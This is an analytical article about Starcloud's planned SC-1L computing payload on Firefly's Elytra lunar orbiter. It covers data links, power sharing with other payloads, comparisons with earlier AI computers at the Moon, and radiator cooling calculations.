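SC-1L then receives the images. The base unit's main data port is a gigabit Ethernet connection, which could pass on about eight uncompressed frames per second from a single camera. For anything faster, Solux would have to compress the video or select frames first. SC-1L could also get the images less directly, through the main electronics of the Elytra spacecraft. Firefly Aerospace designed Elytra's own edge computer to receive camera data that way. The speed of that route is unknown.

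The least clear part is what SC-1L will do with the images. Its output could be a list of objects, a position or a selection of the best pictures. Because Solux can store images, SC-1L doesn't have to process them as they are taken. It could wait until Elytra has spare power and process them all in one batch.

Finally, Elytra's radio sends the result to a ground station on Earth. If Elytra is behind the Moon as seen from Earth, the result has to wait until the spacecraft comes back into view. "Rapidly" therefore can't mean instantly, though a short result should take very little time to send once the link is available.

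### An illustration: looking for a faint spacecraft

As an example of what SC-1L could do, suppose Firefly wants to know whether another spacecraft is passing through a patch of sky near Elytra. Solux takes 100 frames of the patch, but the other craft is too faint to distinguish from the noise in any single frame.

The craft moves, so its light falls on different pixels in each frame, and simply adding the frames together would blur it. SC-1L can instead assume a speed and direction, shift each frame to cancel out that movement, and then add them. When the assumed movement matches the craft's, its light collects in one spot while the noise partly averages out. Otherwise, the light stays blurred. With 100 frames, the method can find objects about ten times fainter than a single frame can show, because random noise grows only with the square root of the number of frames.

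SC-1L would have to try thousands of guesses, which suits a GPU because each guess is independent. A neural network could then discard false alarms such as faulty pixels. The output would be a time, direction and brightness, perhaps with a small cutout of the combined image so that people on Earth can judge whether the object is real.

The task fits Firefly's business, since the company offers Solux for tracking objects between Earth and the Moon. The output would also be easy to check. Firefly could send the original 100 frames to Earth once, and Starcloud could repeat the calculation on an identical chip and compare the results.

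### Sharing the spacecraft with COLLINS and Ocula

NASA's six payloads travel on Blue Ghost and its rover. They need Elytra only as a relay and will have finished by the time SC-1L starts. SC-1L will share Elytra with COLLINS and Ocula's telescopes. Firefly doesn't count the telescopes among the mission's eight payloads, presumably because it owns the imaging service, but they need the same electricity and radio.

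COLLINS is a receiver that will test satellite navigation in lunar orbit. GPS and Europe's Galileo were built for users on or near Earth, so their satellites point their antennas at the ground. Some of the signal passes Earth's edge, and a sensitive receiver at the Moon can pick it up. QASCOM's earlier instrument, LuGRE, did this on the lunar surface during Blue Ghost Mission 1, the first time anyone had tracked such signals there. COLLINS will try to do the same from orbit, and will also use signals from future navigation services built for the Moon, including the European Space Agency's Moonlight.

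Firefly Aerospace has not made the order of operations entirely clear. It says both commercial payloads will operate after the surface mission. In November, Schnautz described the relay for Blue Ghost and the six months of COLLINS, followed by Ocula imaging, but did not say where SC-1L fits in that sequence. Most likely, SC-1L will share Elytra with COLLINS at first and, if it runs for more than six months, with Ocula after that. If Firefly instead waited for COLLINS to finish, SC-1L would start at least eight months after launch.

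| User of Elytra | When | Likely demand for power | Pointing | Likely demand for radio time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Ghost relay | About 14 days after landing | Moderate | Toward the lander and Earth | High |
| COLLINS | Six months, with an option to extend | Low | Antenna toward Earth for GPS and Galileo | Low |
| SC-1L | After the surface mission, length unknown | High, if it carries a large GPU | Depends on the Solux cameras in use | Low, if it sends only results |
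| Ocula | Five years | Moderate | Telescopes toward the Moon | High |

The entries for power and radio are estimates from the type of equipment, as Firefly and its customers have published no requirements.

COLLINS and Ocula are the two payloads most likely to have conflicting pointing requirements. Seen from the Moon, most navigation satellites lie within about five degrees of Earth, so COLLINS will presumably need its antenna to face that way. Firefly Aerospace's *New Ocula imaging service offers high-resolution ultraviolet and visible spectrum imaging* (2025) describes telescopes that photograph the lunar surface, and these have to point at it and hold steady. If the telescopes and antenna are both fixed to Elytra's body, turning the spacecraft to aim one may point the other away from its target. SC-1L should be easier to accommodate, because Solux's several wide-angle cameras can see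 in many directions at once and any stored images will do for a test. The exceptions would be tasks like the search for a faint spacecraft, which need a camera to stay on one patch of sky.

SC-1L's electricity use could be the biggest problem it causes for the other payloads. A navigation receiver usually needs tens of watts at most, while a large GPU might use more than everything else on board combined, excluding the heaters. But a computer can work in bursts, while a navigation experiment often needs long, unbroken tracking to show how accurate its positions are. The simplest arrangement would be to give COLLINS the small amount of power it needs continuously and run SC-1L when the battery is full.

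SC-1L could also interfere with COLLINS by radio. Fast processors emit radio noise, and an H100's clock can run at one to two billion cycles per second, the range in which GPS and Galileo transmit. The signals COLLINS has to detect are extremely weak by the time they reach the Moon. Engineers routinely deal with this problem by shielding the equipment and testing it all together before launch. If some noise still gets through, Firefly can run the two payloads at different times, though each would then run for fewer hours.

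Radio time to Earth shouldn't be a serious problem while SC-1L shares Elytra with COLLINS, since neither needs to send much. Ocula will demand more of it because its images are large. An Nvidia processor on the telescopes will select what to send, but Firefly still has a reason to send many images, since it earns money from those that reach customers.

If SC-1L estimates Elytra's position from camera images, Starcloud could check those estimates against independent ones from COLLINS, which is on the same spacecraft. Nobody has announced such a test, but it would need no extra hardware, only an agreement to share the data.

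Firefly will have to settle most of these conflicts through scheduling. The published plans don't guarantee SC-1L a set number of hours, though Starcloud's contract may well. If it doesn't, Starcloud's computer would be the easiest of the three to switch off when Elytra is short of power.

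## Why process data in lunar orbit instead of sending it to Earth?

Companies that want computers near the Moon give three reasons: the link to Earth has a low data rate, signals take time to travel, and spacecraft are sometimes out of contact. For SC-1L, the low data rate matters most, because Elytra's cameras can produce far more data than its radio can send. But a better radio or a laser link would also help, and neither Firefly nor Starcloud has named a task at the Moon that needs a chip as large as an H100.

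### How fast can data leave the Moon?

Blue Ghost landed on 2 March 2025, and later that day it began sending data to a ground station in Hawaii at 10 megabits per second. SSC (2025), the company that runs the station, called this the highest rate ever achieved between Earth and the lunar surface. Elytra Dark's published rate from lunar orbit is also 10 megabits per second.

Radio can do much better than that. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter (LRO), which has mapped the Moon since 2009, sends its science data at 100 megabits per second. It uses a 40-watt transmitter and a 75 cm dish to reach an 18-meter antenna at White Sands, New Mexico (Morabito and Heckman, 2020, *Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter K-band (26 GHz) Signal Analysis*). LRO transmits at a high frequency, which leaves room for more data but makes the signal more sensitive to rain. The weather has done little harm in practice,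 and about 99% of 22 million signal measurements fell within the safety margin that the paper recommends.

Lasers have a far higher frequency than radio. Infrared light can carry 10 to 100 times as much data per second, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2026), which built the laser terminal for Artemis II, the crewed flight around the Moon in April 2026. The laser reached 260 megabits per second during the flight, while NASA says the radio systems supporting the mission reached only single-digit megabits per second. China has tested a two-way laser link over more than 400,000 km, with 100 megabits per second toward Earth, as reported in Xinhua's *Chinese researchers complete Earth-Moon two-way laser link test* (2026). The fastest of these tests was also the earliest, an experiment on NASA's LADEE orbiter that reached its goal of 622 megabits per second in 2013.

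Blue Ghost's first mission is a useful yardstick for these rates, since Firefly Aerospace (2025) gives its total: nearly 120 gigabytes, collected on the way to the Moon, during the landing and on the surface. A byte is eight bits, so 120 gigabytes is 960,000 megabits. At 10 megabits per second, sending it takes

960,000 ÷ 10 = 96,000 seconds, or about 27 hours.

Sending 120 gigabytes of data to Earth takes 2.7 hours at 100 megabits per second. If a computer in orbit kept only the most useful 1%, the remaining 1.2 gigabytes would take 16 minutes to send, even at 10 megabits per second.

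| Link to Earth | Megabits per second | Time for 120 GB | Time for 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Ghost and Elytra Dark, radio | 10 | 27 hours | 16 minutes |
| LRO, radio | 100 | 2.7 hours | 96 seconds |
| Chinese test, laser | 100 | 2.7 hours | 96 seconds |
| Artemis II, laser | 260 | 62 minutes | 37 seconds |
| LADEE, laser | 622 | 26 minutes | 15 seconds |

These times assume a continuous link. LRO makes about six passes a day over White Sands, each about an hour long. On that schedule, Elytra would need four and a half days to send 120 gigabytes, while the selected 1% would fit easily into one pass.

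### Does Elytra need the saving?

The 27-hour figure makes Blue Ghost's data look like a stronger case for onboard processing than it is. The mission lasted 60 days, so it produced an average of 2 gigabytes a day, which a 10-megabit link can send in less than half an hour. NVIDIA points out that scientists were still working through the data more than a year after the landing. But by then the data was on Earth, where adding GPUs would have been a cheaper way to speed up the work than putting a faster computer at the Moon.

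Onboard processing is hard to avoid when a spacecraft keeps collecting data faster than it can send it. Elytra could send 27 gigabytes a day with six hours of daily contact at 10 megabits per second. One camera on Solux, Firefly's vision system, would produce that much in about a minute of full-speed video, if it performs as the company's brochure describes. Elytra would then have to process the video onboard, discard most of it or record less.

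Recording less is often fine. The lunar surface hardly changes, so a mapping mission can photograph each area once and send the pictures slowly. LRO works more or less this way. It has two 100-gigabyte recorders that store data for later transmission, according to the PDS Geosciences Node, a NASA data archive. eoPortal's *LRO (Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter)* gives its daily volume as 572 gigabits, or about 72 gigabytes, which takes 1.6 hours to send at full speed. But a spacecraft watching for something brief and unpredictable, such as an unknown object crossing the sky, has to keep taking pictures, and nearly all of them will show nothing of interest. An onboard computer can avoid sending those pictures to Earth.

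### A delay of 2.6 seconds

Radio and laser signals both travel at the speed of light, so no improvement in equipment will make them arrive sooner. The Moon is on average 384,400 km away, and light covers 299,792 km each second:

round trip = 2 × 384,400 ÷ 299,792 = 2.56 seconds

The Moon's distance from Earth varies over the month. Morabito and Heckman give distances of 352,716 to 412,754 km between LRO and White Sands, so a signal takes 2.35 to 2.75 seconds to make the round trip. Ground equipment adds a little more delay.

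Landing is the clearest example of a task that can't wait for a command from Earth. A lander falling at 40 meters per second drops about 100 meters in the time it takes a picture to reach Earth and a command to come back. Blue Ghost therefore used its own vision software to pick the landing spot in the final hour of descent, according to Firefly Aerospace's *Firefly Blue Ghost Mission 1 to the Moon*.

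Docking is slower but has less room for error. At a closing speed of 10 cm per second, two spacecraft move 26 cm closer during the 2.6-second delay, which could be enough to miss a latch. Two craft on a head-on course in low lunar orbit close at about 3.3 km per second, or more than 8 km during the delay. But operators can usually predict such encounters hours or days ahead, so the delay matters mainly if nobody knew about the other object.

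A delay of a couple of seconds makes driving a rover from Earth harder but still possible. Soviet operators drove the two Lunokhod rovers this way in the early 1970s by going slowly. For mapping, mineral surveys and most other science, the delay makes no difference. It also doesn't reduce the amount of data a link can carry. The first picture arrives 1.3 seconds after it leaves, and the others follow at the normal rate.

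None of this gives SC-1L much advantage in its current job. Its results will take the same 1.3 seconds to reach Earth as a raw picture would. It will also start work after Blue Ghost has landed, too late to help with the descent. Onboard computing removes the delay only when something at the Moon acts on the results, for example if Elytra changed course to avoid an object that SC-1L had found. Firefly hasn't announced such a test.

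Companies in this field often use "latency" to mean a longer wait than the travel time of light. In Firefly Aerospace (2026), Deepu Talla, a vice president at Nvidia, cites "latency and bandwidth constraints" as reasons to process data on board. For a large set of images, most of the wait comes from the slow link and the time until the next contact.

### Behind the Moon

A spacecraft orbiting the Moon usually passes behind it once per orbit, and the Moon then blocks all radio and laser signals between the spacecraft and Earth. The length of each blackout depends on the orbit. LRO flew about 50 km above the surface in the period that Morabito and Heckman studied. At that height, one orbit takes roughly 113 minutes. If the orbit passes directly behind the Moon as seen from Earth, the spacecraft is out of sight for 42% of it, or 48 minutes. That leaves a little over an hour of visibility, in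 line with LRO's one-hour passes.

Less of a higher orbit is hidden from Earth, but the spacecraft moves more slowly and takes longer to complete a lap. At 1,000 km, 22% of the orbit is hidden, and the gap in contact still lasts about 47 minutes. Firefly hasn't published Elytra's altitude, but the gap would be about the same at either height.

Some lunar orbits keep a spacecraft in view of Earth for part of each month. The Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter passes over the Moon's poles, and about every two weeks its orbit is face-on to Earth, so the spacecraft circles the visible edge of the Moon without going behind it. An operator also needs several ground stations around the world to listen whenever the spacecraft is visible, because any one station loses sight of the Moon for part of each day as Earth turns.

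A gap of 48 minutes is more than a thousand times as long as the signal delay, and it affects more tasks. If a part overheats or an unknown object approaches while Elytra is behind the Moon, people on Earth can't respond until the spacecraft reappears. Spacecraft already handle the simplest emergencies themselves by switching to a safe mode, shutting down everything they don't need and waiting for instructions. AI software could in principle let them do more, such as distinguishing a real threat from a faulty sensor and continuing their work.

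Relay satellites are the other solution. A relay has a line of sight to both the spacecraft and Earth, or passes data to another relay that can reach Earth. *Building the Connectivity Backbone for the Next Era of Lunar Exploration* (Waterman, 2026) describes NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) as racing to build such a network. ESA's first lunar relay, Lunar Pathfinder, is due to travel to the Moon with Blue Ghost Mission 2. According to NASA, it will use two radio bands to communicate with spacecraft on and around the Moon and a third to communicate with Earth. The mission's lander will carry a radio telescope to the far side, and Lunar Pathfinder will relay the telescope's data, according to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). The lander will also be able to communicate with the mission's Elytra spacecraft.

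The American company Intuitive Machines is building a larger network for NASA, starting with the Altus-1 satellite. NASA says that without relays it would have far fewer places to land near the South Pole, because many sites there lack direct contact with Earth. When it announced contract awards in June 2026, NASA said it would also seek a constellation of relays for its Moon Base.

If these networks work as planned, a spacecraft that can connect to them will rarely be out of contact with Earth for 48 minutes. It will still share the relay's capacity with other users, and sending signals through the relay will slightly increase the delay. Relays would therefore remove much of the third reason for computing near the Moon, but not the other two. Firefly hasn't said whether Elytra will use any of these relays while it hosts SC-1L.

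### The case for sending everything

Software that keeps only 1% of the data needs criteria, set in advance, for what will matter. Blue Ghost's pictures of a sunset and a solar eclipse from the lunar surface may help explain whether dust floats above the ground and why the horizon sometimes glows. A program that kept only images of landing hazards would have discarded them. In September 2025 NASA agreed to pay Firefly $10 million for these pictures and other data beyond the original contract. Even if the purchase had covered all 120 gigabytes, the price would be about $83,000 per gigabyte. Elytra's radio can send a gigabyte in 13 minutes, so a company that sells lunar data at that price should be very reluctant to delete any.

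Old images can also have new uses. Pulse 2.0's *Intuitive Machines* reports that Intuitive Machines plans to load the archive from LRO's camera into its relay satellites to help other spacecraft navigate. Checking the AI also requires raw images. If SC-1L classifies a patch of sky as empty and then deletes the frames, nobody can check whether it missed something.

One compromise is to send the results first and keep the raw data on board until someone asks for it. Solux's one terabyte of storage would help, but sending a full terabyte to Earth at 27 gigabytes a day would take 37 days. In the meantime, Elytra would have to overwrite older data or wait to record more.

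A faster link would make the choice easier. Artemis II's mission operators originally had one hour of laser time a day. At the top speed of 260 megabits per second, an hour would carry 117 gigabytes, almost as much as Blue Ghost returned in its whole mission. In practice, NASA's record was 26 gigabytes in under an hour, and the laser link exchanged 484 gigabytes over the whole flight. That was still enough to empty several cameras' memory cards so the crew could reuse them. MIT Lincoln Laboratory thinks the same system could send at least ten times as much with better data handling.

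Lasers would also send software to lunar orbit faster. *Optical Communications for Artemis II Crewed Moon Mission* gives a rate of 20 megabits per second from Earth to the spacecraft. At that speed, a 54-gigabyte AI model would arrive in six hours, compared with 40 days over Elytra's radio.

Clouds block laser links, so NASA put its main ground stations in high, dry places. A tiny error in aim can also make the beam miss by kilometers, and controllers sometimes had to turn the Artemis II spacecraft to keep its laser in view of the ground. The light reaching Earth is so faint that the Chinese team's telescopes received only a few photons at a time. But the equipment is becoming more common. An Australian ground station received the full 260 megabits per second using commercial parts, and NASA plans to put SpaceX's small Starlink lasers on Orion, its crew capsule. More than 25,000 of the lasers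 they are based on already work in Earth orbit.

Firefly could improve on 10 megabits per second without a laser. LRO has sent data ten times as fast for years with a 40-watt transmitter, while an H100 can draw several hundred watts. If the only aim were to make better use of Elytra's cameras, a better antenna and radio would probably be a more sensible use of its electricity. But even the Artemis II laser would need to be about 14 times as fast to keep up with one Solux camera at full speed.

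### What would need a data-center GPU?

Onboard processing doesn't require a large GPU. Firefly plans to use a small Nvidia Jetson to process its Ocula images, including for mapping and mineral detection. Firefly Aerospace (2024) lists navigation from camera images, fault detection and tracking objects in space as jobs for Elytra's own onboard computer. Together, these tasks cover most of the proposed uses for AI in lunar orbit.

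The search for a faint spacecraft described earlier shows how demanding a job has to be before a small chip falls short. SC-1L would shift and add frames for many possible combinations of speed and direction. Suppose it tried 10,000. Solux's main data port can pass on about eight frames per second, each with 12.4 million pixels, so keeping up would take

8 × 12.4 million × 10,000 = about 1 trillion additions per second.

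The AI processor already inside Solux has a peak speed of 15 trillion operations per second. Real programs run well below peak speed because chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory, but a small processor might still be fast enough. Searching a million combinations would require 100 trillion additions per second, and something like an H100 would start to make sense. A search that fine would be worthwhile only if Firefly knew very little about how the object was moving and needed the answer quickly.

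Another possible use is running large general-purpose models. An operator might ask in plain words what had changed around a lander since yesterday, and a model with tens of billions of parameters would handle such an open question better than a small program trained to count craters. But if the operator is on Earth and there are only a few pictures, Elytra could send those instead. Retraining a model on new lunar images would also use a big GPU, though engineers could do that on Earth and send up only the changes to the model.

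The most convincing use is a shared computer for many machines at the Moon. Firefly Aerospace presents SC-1L as a step toward a data center in lunar orbit serving equipment on the surface and in space. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so it arrives 160,000 times as strong over 1,000 km as over 400,000 km. A small rover could therefore send far more data to a nearby orbiter than to Earth with the same transmitter. If dozens of rovers and landers sent their data to the orbiter, one large GPU there could do work that would otherwise require a separate computer on each machine.

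A single spacecraft couldn't provide that service reliably. An orbiter at LRO's height of 50 km is above the horizon for less than nine minutes per pass from any point on the surface, and on most laps it doesn't come into view at all. A rover that depended on it would be out of contact most of the time. Several satellites in higher orbits could provide steady coverage, but they would be much like the relay networks that NASA and ESA already want, and the owners of those relays would be well placed to add the computers themselves.

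### Who might pay?

NASA has the most money at stake. Its relay contract with Intuitive Machines could be worth $4.82 billion if the agency uses every option, according to SpaceNews. NVIDIA says NASA is planning about 30 robotic landings in the coming years. Each lander will produce data, and some will need help with navigation or hazards. But the relay contract is for communications and navigation, and NASA's $10 million purchase from Firefly was for data, so neither shows that the agency would pay for computing in lunar orbit.

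The US Space Force may have a better reason than scientists to process data in lunar orbit. NVIDIA names it among the customers for Firefly's lunar data, and Firefly wants its software to combine several data feeds on board to track spacecraft that change course. Onboard computing suits this work because the cameras have to run continuously, nearly all the frames are empty, and a late warning is less useful. The military might also pay for a faster answer when a scientist would be happy to wait.

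NVIDIA's list also includes mining and energy companies. In an article that ASDNews reposted as *Firefly Lights the Way to Lunar Data Services*, Firefly's chief executive, Jason Kim, suggests looking for ilmenite, a mineral that can indicate helium-3, a possible fuel for fusion power. Such companies would want accurate maps, but it wouldn't matter to them whether the maps were made in orbit or on Earth, because the deposits have been there for billions of years and the companies could wait for the data to be sent down.

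Firefly itself could be the first real user. It has contracts to send two more Elytras to the Moon after Mission 2, which would give it three spacecraft taking pictures for Ocula. If SC-1L could find more in those pictures than the small processors on the telescopes, Firefly could sell the results without finding customers to rent a GPU near the Moon. The companies haven't announced such an arrangement, and the small processors may be good enough.

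## Would it be the first AI computer at the Moon?

SC-1L won't be the first computer to run AI at the Moon. An Amazon voice assistant did that in 2022, and two purpose-built AI computers should get there before 2028: a small Nvidia module on Firefly's next Elytra and a Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) computer on a rover. Neither had launched by mid-November 2026. SC-1L could still carry the first data-center GPU into lunar orbit, but accounts of the mission don't name its chip.

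The voice assistant was Alexa, which flew on Artemis I, NASA's uncrewed test of the Orion capsule. The capsule spent about six days in a high orbit around the Moon. It carried a console called Callisto, built by Lockheed Martin, Amazon and Cisco, with a version of Alexa that could interpret spoken commands without an internet connection. People in Houston spoke to Alexa because there was no crew on board.

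In January 2024, Japan's LEV-2, a rover weighing about 250 grams, did a job closer to SC-1L's. It photographed the lander that had brought it to the Moon, and its onboard software chose the best pictures to send to Earth, which is a form of edge computing.

### Lonestar's data storage

Lonestar Data Holdings, a Florida company, used the term "data center" for lunar projects well before Starcloud did. Its first test, Independence, flew in February 2024 on an Intuitive Machines lander. It was software that stored a copy of the US Declaration of Independence on the lander's computer. Lonestar's second payload, Freedom, was a physical box, which is why The Space Review's *The future of data storage?* calls it the first "hardware" data center on the Moon.

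Freedom was the size of a shoebox and held solid-state drives, the kind of storage most laptops use. Its customers included the State of Florida, the government of the Isle of Man and the band Imagine Dragons, according to Sriram in *Lonestar's moonshot*. Lonestar was selling them storage and disaster recovery, meaning a spare copy of their data beyond the reach of floods and wars on Earth. Its chief executive, Chris Stott, said Lonestar wasn't aiming at work that needs a quick response. A data center in Tampa provided backup on the ground.

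The same article mentions Starcloud under its old name, Lumen Orbit, which had just raised money at a valuation of $40 million. Lonestar's valuation was less than $30 million. Starcloud's has since grown more than fiftyfold.

Freedom launched in late February 2025 on Athena, Intuitive Machines' second lander. Lonestar reported successfully testing the unit's storage and some data processing during the flight. On 6 March Athena reached the surface near the south pole and ended up on its side in a crater. The lander's solar panels couldn't recharge its batteries, and Intuitive Machines declared the mission over the next day. Freedom depended on the lander for electricity, so it can't have worked on the surface for much longer than a day.

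The Space Review writes that the data center "landed successfully" and treats this as proof that storage beyond Earth is technically possible. The tests during the flight are better evidence of that than the landing. But a backup service has to keep data safe for years, and Freedom's mission ended about nine days after launch. Freedom also had no announced AI work, so it only prevents SC-1L from being the first commercial data center hardware at the Moon.

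### The Jetson on Ocula's telescopes

Firefly's Ocula imaging service is the closest rival to SC-1L, because it will also process pictures on an Elytra in lunar orbit. In the headline of its announcement, NVIDIA wrote that Firefly "Operates NVIDIA Jetson in Lunar Orbit for the First Time", but as of December 2026 the Jetson has not yet operated near the Moon. Blue Ghost Mission 2, which will carry the module, is due to launch no earlier than 2027.

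Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research center, has built the telescopes with the Jetson embedded in them. Firefly checked in April 2026 that they fit on the spacecraft. The module will run software from SciTec, a Firefly subsidiary whose algorithms, according to Firefly Aerospace (2026), have already worked on national security missions in Earth orbit.

Jason Kim, Firefly's chief executive, said the company would do AI processing around the Moon "for the first time in history". Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because Alexa had already run there. If Kim meant a commercial service that uses AI to analyze pictures of the Moon from orbit, the claim looks sound, provided that Mission 2 works. In that case, SC-1L would arrive at least some months after another AI computer had started similar work for Firefly on the same type of spacecraft.

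### The computer on the FLIP rover

HPE's candidate is Spaceborne Computer-4, which will ride to Nobile Crater, near the lunar south pole, on FLIP, a 480 kg rover from the California company Astrolab. HPE delivered the computer in February 2026, and Astrolab has mounted it on the rover. The lander that will carry them, Griffin-1, comes from the Pittsburgh company Voyager, formerly called Astrobotic. Griffin-1 passed its inspections in October, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh's lunar lander passes inspections. Next stop — the moon* (2026).

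FLIP could have launched as early as November, but it had not launched by November 16, when Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026) gave the date as late 2026, on a Falcon Heavy rocket. Even if it launched soon afterwards, it would still have had to reach the Moon, land and get the rover to the ground. The computer was therefore very unlikely to be working on the surface by early December.

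HardverFokusz.hu's *HPE szuperszámítógép indul a Holdra 2026-ban* (2026) gives the machine's weight as 1.2 kg, about the same as a single H100 card without its server, and says that it runs on the rover's batteries and solar panels. The machine has a low-power processor and GPU. ServeTheHome's *This is the Storage of Spaceborne Computer 4* describes a radiator in place of fans, which would have no air to blow, and a Kioxia consumer drive of the kind used in cheap office PCs. Kioxia had already tested its drives for years on the International Space Station, and low weight mattered most for this trip.

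*NASA And HPE Are Launching An AI Supercomputer Straight To The Moon* (Leong, 2026) and *A supercomputer is about to launch to the moon* (Gohd, 2026) both call HPE's computer a supercomputer. HPE itself says only that it expects to run the first high-performance computing benchmarks on the lunar surface. One of them, LINPACK, times how fast a machine solves a large set of equations. The official ranking of the world's supercomputers uses it, but a cheap hobby computer can run it too. El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, scored about 1.7 million trillion calculations per second on LINPACK. Matching that would take about 26,000 H100s at their theoretical peak, so SC-1L wouldn't be a supercomputer either.

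The planned AI tests are more relevant to SC-1L. Tom's Hardware's *HPE says it will run the first supercomputer benchmarks on the Moon* lists image recognition, processing of laser scans of the terrain, and a language model that searches stored documents before answering. NASA also wants to test whether three AI models, trained separately on data from Earth, the space station and the Moon, can work together. *Astrolab's FLIP rover to run first large language models on the moon* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review, says the models will analyze camera and laser data to help the rover navigate safely and reduce how much data it has to transmit. These aims overlap a good deal with the case for SC-1L.

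HPE also has a longer record in space than Starcloud. Its first three Spaceborne computers each ran for more than two years on the space station. In August 2024, HPE ran what it believes was the first large language model in space, more than a year before Starcloud-1 ran Gemma. But Spaceborne Computer-4 won't have astronauts nearby, as the earlier machines did.

### How do the chips compare with an H100?

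Nvidia sells several Jetson models, and neither Nvidia nor Firefly has said which one is on the telescopes, so the table uses a large and a small model from the Orin series as examples. The speeds are Nvidia's advertised figures for simple 8-bit arithmetic. They assume that the chip can skip half of an AI model's values because those values are zero. Without that shortcut, the speeds fall by roughly half.

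| Processor | Where it might operate | Maximum power | Trillion operations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, server version | SC-1L, if Starcloud repeats its first choice | 700 W | 3,958 | 80 GB |
| H100, plug-in card | SC-1L, as above | 350 W | 3,026 | 80 GB |
| Jetson AGX Orin | Ocula, as one possibility | 60 W | 275 | 64 GB |
| Jetson Orin Nano | Ocula, as another | 25 W | 67 | 8 GB |
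| Spaceborne Computer-4 | FLIP | Probably tens of watts | Unknown | Unknown |

Freedom isn't in the table because it was mainly for storage. The estimate for HPE's computer is a guess based on its size and lack of fans, which suggest it is in the same class as a Jetson.

The server version of the H100 is about 14 times as fast as the larger Jetson, so the Jetson would need 14 minutes for a job that the H100 finishes in one. The energy they use is much closer:

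H100: 700 watts × 1 minute = about 12 watt-hours

Jetson AGX Orin: 60 watts × 14.4 minutes = about 14 watt-hours

The plug-in H100 does better, at about 8 watt-hours. But it needs a separate processor to run it, which also uses electricity, while a Jetson is a complete computer. The H100 therefore won't give Elytra many times more computing per watt-hour than a Jetson would. Its main advantage on a spacecraft with limited power is that it finishes sooner.

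Language models show the same gap. To produce each token, which is a word or part of a word, a chip normally has to read the whole model from its memory. The server version of the H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second and the Jetson AGX Orin about 205, so with the 54-gigabyte Gemma their top speeds are roughly:

H100: 3,350 ÷ 54 = 62 tokens per second

Jetson AGX Orin: 205 ÷ 54 = 3.8 tokens per second

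At 3.8 tokens per second, text appears a little more slowly than most people read. That would be tolerable for a daily report on what Elytra's cameras had seen, but too slow for a model that had to work through thousands of images. The Orin Nano couldn't fit the model in its memory.

All of this matters for SC-1L only if it carries an H100 or a similar chip, which would probably make it at least ten times as fast as any AI computer now on its way to the Moon. If Starcloud has chosen a Jetson instead, SC-1L would be about as powerful as the module Firefly plans to fly on the mission before it.

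### Which firsts are left?

"First AI computer at the Moon" combines several largely unrelated achievements. Storing a file doesn't require an AI chip, and what a rover does on the surface doesn't count as a first in orbit.

| Achievement | Who has done it or is likely to | Could SC-1L claim it in 2028? |
|---|---|---|
| Storing customers' data at the Moon | Lonestar, in 2025 | No |
| Edge computing on the surface | LEV-2, by 2024 | No |
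| "Supercomputer" benchmarks on the surface | HPE, if Griffin-1 lands safely | No, because it stays in orbit |
| Language model on the surface | HPE, if Griffin-1 lands safely | No, for the same reason |
| AI analysis of images in lunar orbit | Firefly's Ocula, in 2027 at the earliest | Only if Ocula fails or is very late |
| Large language model in lunar orbit | None of these projects has announced one | Yes, if Starcloud loads one |
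| Training an AI model in lunar orbit | None of these projects has announced it | Yes, if Starcloud tries it |
| Data-center GPU in lunar orbit | None of these projects has announced one | Yes, if it carries one |

Starcloud could easily claim the second and third rows from the bottom. It has already done both in Earth orbit, and even a Jetson could train a small model, though slowly. Either could make headlines in 2028 while giving engineers little evidence of whether SC-1L was useful.

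The data-center GPU is the most substantial of the three possible firsts, because nobody is known to have operated one at the Moon. Starcloud could still lose that first to Firefly, its host. Nvidia says Firefly plans to use newer Nvidia platforms for Ocula on later missions, including the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module. Vera Rubin is a family of Nvidia data-center chips two generations newer than the H100. Firefly hasn't said which mission would get the module, but the next one after Mission 2 is Mission 3. If the module were ready in time, it could fly on the same Elytra as Starcloud's GPU, and the first data-center-class processor to operate in lunar orbit would be whichever one Firefly switched on first.

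## Can the payload be powered and cooled?

A spacecraft in lunar orbit could power and cool a computer like the one on Starcloud-1, though probably not all the time. Starcloud-1 draws up to about a kilowatt. At the Moon, a computer drawing that much power would need about two square meters of radiator, and more if the radiator faced warm ground. It would also need about 0.8 kilowatt-hours from a battery on each pass through the Moon's shadow. Running the computer for only 20 minutes per orbit would cut both the radiator area and the battery energy by more than half.

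The real figures aren't public, so the calculations below assume that the computer uses 1 kilowatt and that Elytra flies in a circular orbit 100 km above the Moon. If SC-1L instead carries something like a 60-watt Jetson, the radiator and battery needs shrink by a factor of about 17, and neither is much of a problem.

### Cooling without air

Data centers on the ground use air or water to carry heat away from their chips. A vacuum has nothing to carry the heat, so a computer in space can lose heat only as infrared light, which every warm object emits.

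The one exception is to discard material that carries the heat away, as the Apollo lunar module did by evaporating water into space. Cooling a one-kilowatt computer that way would use more than 30 kg of water a day, so SC-1L will need a radiator.

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the amount of heat a radiator emits:

P = εσAT⁴

- P is the power it emits, in watts.
- ε is the emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 that compares the surface with a perfect emitter.
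- σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.
- A is the area in square meters.
- T is the temperature in kelvin, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273.

Take a radiator at 320 kelvin (47 °C) with an emissivity of 0.9. Each square meter emits

0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 320⁴ = 535 watts.

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the one-kilowatt computer needs 1,000 ÷ 535 = 1.9 square meters of panel, a little more than the area of a door. This assumes that nothing else warms the panel.

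The temperature is realistic. In MCJ's podcast interview *AI Hits a Power Wall. Starcloud Launches Data Centers Into Orbit* (2026), Johnston spoke of keeping Starcloud's radiators at about 50 °C. A hotter radiator could be much smaller, because the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, but hot chips wear out sooner. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Greetings, Earthlings*, Johnston suggested using a heat pump, which works like a refrigerator, to take fluid from the chips at 60 °C and run the radiator at 100 °C.

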